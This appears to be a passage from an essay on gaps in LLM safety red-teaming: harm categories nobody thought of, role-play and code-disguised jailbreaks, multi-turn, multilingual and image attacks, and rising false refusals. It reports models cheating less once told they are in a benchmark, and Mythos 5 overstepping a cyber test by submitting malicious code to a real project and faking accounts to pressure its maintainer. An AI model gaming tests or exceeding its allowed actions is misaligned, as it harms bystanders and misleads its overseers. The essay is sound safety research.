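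A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tests in which models had an opportunity to cheat. Adding one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days. Still, the added line reduced Fable 5.2's rate of observed failures almost fivefold without any change to the model, compared with Meta's fourfold reduction over all its exercises.

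Meta's result probably has a different explanation, because a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 is unlikely to have recognised a test and adjusted its behaviour. For current models, the risk depends on the kind of test. A chat model that refuses a request resembling a red-teamer's attack will probably refuse the same request from a real attacker. An agent in an artificial work environment may behave well because it detects that the environment is artificial, and that clue is missing in real work. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of peralice's test environments, but it cheated on a task from an ordinary coding benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws.

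## Harms that single-turn English red-teaming leaves for later

Red-teamers only count the kinds of failure they look for. If nobody in the first round asks for malicious code, the harm model gets no labels for it, but the policy still trains against the harm model's scores whenever a user asks for some. Those scores may be right, since refusals read much the same whatever the request was, but the team has no evidence either way.

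Repeating the test on the same prompts doesn't help. The overall violation rate *V* is an average over categories of harm:

$$V = \sum_c w_c v_c$$

Here *w_c* is the category's share of the test prompts and *v_c* is the violation rate within it. A category without prompts has a weight of zero, so its violation rate can't affect *V*. Adding a handful of prompts changes *V* little. Suppose 1,990 prompts about familiar harms have a violation rate of 2%, and 10 prompts asking for malicious code have a rate of 60%. The overall rate is still low, at 2.3%.

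Gaps can also pass from one project to the next, because teams reuse each other's data. Meta trained its safety reward model partly on Anthropic's comparisons, and Safe RLHF took most of its first-round prompts from public safety datasets. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, built their attacker model from the 38,961 conversations Anthropic had published, so any harm missing from those conversations had a good chance of being missing from later work too.

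### What the 2022 attackers never tried

Ganguli and colleagues knew of two such gaps, one of which was harmful code. Their models' training data included some Python code, but the researchers observed no attacks that asked for harmful programs. If there were none, the rule of three puts the rate of such requests from these workers below one in 13,000 attacks, so collecting more attacks from the same people would have been a slow way to find the problem. The researchers thought recruiting more domain experts might have produced some of these requests. They could also have mentioned code in the instructions, but they preferred to leave workers free to be creative.

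The other gap was role-play attacks, which were absent from the published data. In informal testing, the researchers found that the RLHF model would produce offensive content if they asked it to act as a malevolent character.

Later projects added prompts for both role-play and malicious code. Role-play became routine, and 254 of the 726 attacks in Van Doren and Ford's study used it. Requests for malicious code now have their own category in some standard lists of harms, but that category doesn't cover other harmful requests disguised as coding tasks. Guo and colleagues tried four single-message attack methods on six models, and this disguise was the most successful, with an average success rate of 44%.

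Reviewers who labelled 1,000 of the 2022 attacks by topic often chose "Other", which also suggests that categories were missing. They could give each attack up to two of 20 tags. Ganguli and colleagues had drawn these tags from two published taxonomies, industry content-moderation rules, and their own reading of the 100 most harmful conversations, but they concluded that a fixed set of tags was unlikely to be comprehensive.

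A reviewer might also pick "Other" for a muddled attack with no clear topic, and reading those conversations would show whether that happened. But there is separate evidence that the list was incomplete. The red team for OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 had reported problems with copyright and trademarks, a category that Anthropic's project neither found nor considered.

### A list of 2,255 harms

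Zhang and colleagues took the opposite approach and started from a list of harms, with eight broad categories divided into 71 axes and then into 2,255 specific descriptors. To build it, they took an existing list of demographic terms and had GPT-4 write similar lists for other kinds of harm. A language model then wrote about 128,000 questions, using six styles of attack based on Meta's. The questions were spread evenly over the list, so even descriptors that people would rarely think of got about 57 each.

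The results show how uneven safety training can be. The researchers put 24,250 of the questions to six models, and GPT-3.5 rated the safety of each answer on a scale that they converted to run from 0 to 100. The table compares two models that started from the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base. One, a version of Alpaca, had only learned to follow instructions, while the other was Meta's chat model. The last column gives the share of Alpaca's shortfall from 100 that the chat model made up:

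| Category | Alpaca | Llama 2 chat | Shortfall made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical behaviour | 43.3 | 97.0 | 95% |
| Crime | 37.0 | 96.5 | 94% |
| Physical and psychological harm | 57.2 | 91.4 | 80% |
| Privacy | 44.0 | 86.1 | 75% |
| Bias | 75.5 | 89.2 | 56% |
| Professional advice | 63.9 | 78.4 | 40% |
| Misinformation | 67.1 | 79.3 | 37% |
| Environmental and social ethics | 66.0 | 76.2 | 30% |

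Safe RLHF's Beaver-v1 was also weakest on environmental and social ethics and on professional advice, scoring about 71 on each. Zhang and colleagues suspect that such differences come from the data used in safety training. That fits the weakness on environmental and social ethics, which Meta's three broad risk groups didn't include, but it doesn't fully explain the weakness on professional advice, which they did include. Meta also found relatively more violations on professional advice in its own evaluation, partly because answers lacked a disclaimer.

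Another possibility is that GPT-3.5 rarely gives top marks on subjects where the right answer isn't a refusal. This can't fully explain the misinformation scores, because Zephyr scored 84, five points more than Llama 2, despite scoring 11 points lower overall.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even a list this long may leave out some malicious intentions, and that it concentrates on natural-language answers rather than code, tools or agents. Spreading questions evenly across harms also doesn't account for how common or serious each one is. A list specifies only the subjects of questions, so new ways of asking about them have to come from elsewhere. Anthropic's role-play attacks, for example, came from people experimenting with the model.

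Open-ended red-teaming misses subjects that attackers don't think of or would rather avoid. To protect workers, Anthropic reasonably encouraged them to stay within their own tolerance for upsetting material, but this probably reduced the number of attacks involving the worst subjects. Child abuse, self-harm and human trafficking were among the less common tags.

Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, and Zhang and colleagues partly did so. They searched the 2022 attacks for each descriptor on their list, used the matches as examples for the question-writing model, and had GPT-4 write examples where they found no match. Any team could use the unmatched descriptors as a quick guide to what its red-teamers had overlooked. The attacks in the "Other" pile could in turn supply new entries for the list.

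Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the list could help make a model safer. They had GPT-3.5 write better answers to 3,808 questions that Zephyr had answered badly, added these pairs to about 62,000 ordinary ones, and retrained the model with DPO. Its safety scores rose, including on two datasets outside the list. But false refusals on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts rose from 2.8% to 16%, close to GPT-4's 13%. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless claim in their introduction that the retraining caused no exaggerated caution.

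### Longer conversations

Anthropic's red-teamers usually talked to the model for one to four turns, whereas Safe RLHF trained only on single questions and answers. Meta compared models on roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts, including 623 multi-turn conversations, which tended to draw more violations than single questions did. Falcon did particularly well on single questions but much worse in conversations. A low violation rate on single questions can therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves when a user persists.

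Zhang and colleagues measured safety over five turns. They trained their attacker to imitate the human side of Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, then had it question the same six models, starting from 2,000 questions on their list. A reward model scored the safety of every answer, and for four of the six models the average score fell with each turn. They also counted how often a score dropped sharply from one turn to the next, which they call the flipping rate.

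Beaver-v1 had one of the lower flipping rates although it had never trained on a conversation, so some of what it learned from single questions apparently carried over. The test may make it look better than it is, though, because the reward model was trained partly on the Safe RLHF team's dataset and could share some errors with that team's cost model.

The low flipping rates were partly due to a weak attacker. When the researchers retrained the attacker on the messages that had lowered each model's score the most, flipping rates rose for all three models they retested, and rose most for those that had resisted best.

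Later training has narrowed this gap. Zephyr's scores improved over all five turns after its repair, even though the bad answers used for the repair came from single questions. Guo and colleagues trained on whole conversations and reduced harm both in conversations and on single prompts. Neither project needed a new harm model between rounds, because new prompts were enough for a clear improvement, at least over five turns. These experiments don't cover conversations of fifty turns, which give an attacker far more opportunities.

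### Other languages

Meta's red-teamers used non-English prompts because they knew that switching languages could get around a model's safety training. But they targeted only the model's English output, and English made up about 90% of its pretraining text. The exercise therefore did not cover, for example, Slovenian answers to Slovenian prompts.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested current open models in up to 60 languages. Models often refuse to translate a harmful request, so the researchers replaced its harmful phrases with neutral placeholders. They translated the rest, then replaced the placeholders with harmful terms, harmless ones, or names and events from the local culture, all in the new language.

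English results don't predict whether a model will comply more or less often with translated harmful requests. Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model, complied with none of 200 harmful requests in English but with 13.7% of the translated versions. By the rule of three, its true compliance rate on English requests of this kind was probably below 1.5%, so chance can't explain the increase. Llama 3.3's rate fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation, and Qwen3.5's stayed below 1% throughout.

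Most models were slightly safer on average when requests included local references, but these requests exposed different failures. With the wording held fixed, the local and general versions succeeded about equally often, yet fewer than half of the requests that succeeded in either version succeeded in both. A team that only translated its English prompts would have missed some of the failures that local references exposed.

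How much can English safety training do by itself? Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, started from two Llama 3.1 models whose refusals other developers had removed. They retrained them with DPO on pairs that always preferred a refusal to a harmful answer. The table gives the average attack success rate in six lower-resource European languages, such as Latvian and Slovak:

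| Languages in training | Pairs | 70 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before retraining) | 0 | 68.7% | 59.0% |
| English | 2,889 | 9.1% | 3.3% |
| Six major languages, including English | 17,334 | 5.2% | 3.9% |
| All twelve except English | 31,779 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 0.8% | 6.0% |

For the larger model, training on English pairs removed most of the harm, although it may partly have revived safety training that the original Llama had received in several languages. Training on all twelve languages worked much better. It also used twelve times as much data, but quantity probably wasn't the main reason. Using six times as much data in major languages lowered the harm rate only from 9.1% to 5.2%. Doubling that data by adding the six missing languages lowered it to 0.8%. In English, the rate was 0.05% after English-only training and zero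 after training on all twelve languages.

The smaller model's results contradict the paper's general conclusion that English alone is not enough, because English-only training left it safer in these languages than training on all twelve did. But English-only training also made it much more likely to reply in the wrong language, and a refusal counts as safe even if the user can't read it. The share of replies in the user's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

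Transfer between languages also depends on the source language. Researchers can find a pattern in a model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, called a "refusal direction", and use it to switch refusals on or off. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that directions taken from English and Belarusian worked in many other languages, while those from Bashkir and Tajik, in which the model was poorly aligned, had little effect in any language. English is therefore a sensible place to start, provided the team tests other languages afterwards.

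Neuwinger and colleagues trained models on their multilingual prompts too, first by fine-tuning and then with DPO on the fine-tuned model's own outputs. The results of both steps together, on the multilingual version of HarmBench and a mathematics test, were:

| Model | Attack success | False refusals | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |
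| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |

The models improved almost as much in languages left out of the training as in those included. Performance on older harms mostly held up. On an existing multilingual toxicity test, Olmo improved while Llama and Apertus became slightly worse. Mathematics performance fell substantially, and the researchers think aggressive fine-tuning and the quality of their general training data may have caused this.

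Olmo's false refusals increased, but some of them were probably justified. Safety experts who spoke the languages agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels they checked but only 65% of the "harmless" ones.

These experiments filled the gap with new prompts and automatic labels. A developer who trains against a harm model also needs it to judge answers in every language, and can't assume that it can. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that two safety classifiers disagreed noticeably about which prompts were harmful. They kept only the prompts that both had flagged, and used a third model to settle disagreements about answers.

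### Harms that take expertise to judge

New prompts are of limited use when labellers can't tell whether the answers are harmful. For example, Anthropic's workers made 916 attempts to extract personal information. An address exposes someone only if it is real, which a labeller can't tell by looking at it. Some of the addresses the models gave turned out not to be real or accurate, and other details, such as social security numbers, were hard to verify.

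Ganguli and colleagues also asked workers to rate how "actionable" harmful answers were, which might have separated working instructions from useless ones. They saw no clear signal in the ratings and didn't report them. For later work, they proposed bringing in organisations that specialise in particular dangers and letting workers flag attacks they weren't qualified to judge.

Meta brought in specialists and tested whether its models could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It describes the findings as marginal and says it mitigated them. This is some reassurance about a 2023 model, but Meta published no figures, and a more capable model could give more useful help. The tests have to be repeated with each generation of models, because an answer that an expert correctly labels "harmless" may be harmless only because the model got the chemistry wrong.

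Expert labels can also correct old data. A specialist could relabel a sample of crowdworkers' comparisons on technical subjects, and the team could then check whether the harm model predicts the specialist's labels or the crowdworkers'.

### Images

Llama 2 and the Beaver models worked only with text, so their developers collected no labels on images. In Van Doren and Ford's study, 26 red-teamers wrote 363 attacks that used an image and matched each with a text-only version. The text-only versions worked slightly better overall, though Qwen VL Plus was more vulnerable to the image versions.

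This suggests that adding images doesn't automatically make a model easier to attack. But in 211 of the 363 image attacks, the harmful request was in the text and the picture was harmless, so a model with safety training on text could still have recognised it. Only the other 152 put the harmful part in the image, either as embedded text or as a harmful picture with an innocent caption, and the average is weak evidence about those attacks.

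The study was also limited to single-turn prompts in US English and three categories of harm. Gaps in coverage can combine. Van Doren and Ford cite work in which writing a harmful request inside an image, in a low-resource language, made it much more likely to succeed.

Ford and colleagues' follow-up found that newer models have not consistently closed the gap. New labels alone would not fix an older text-only system, because a harm model that reads only text cannot detect a harmful picture with a harmless caption. The team needs a harm model that takes images as input.

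### When the harm is in an action

An agent can do harm without writing anything that a labeller would mark as harmful. For example, the same command may be part of an exercise on a simulated network or part of a crime on a real one.

For example, in a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access, the usual cyber safeguards were off, and it took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI (2026).

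Asking the model about such an attack would not have been a reliable test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in cases where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A harm model trained on questions and answers would have given that answer a good score. Mythos 5 also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

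AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default and has improved its sandboxing and monitoring. These changes protect bystanders during tests, but they don't teach a model to stay within its limits. To train for that, a team would need labels on whole sequences of actions from people who know what the agent was allowed to do and which of the systems it touched were real.
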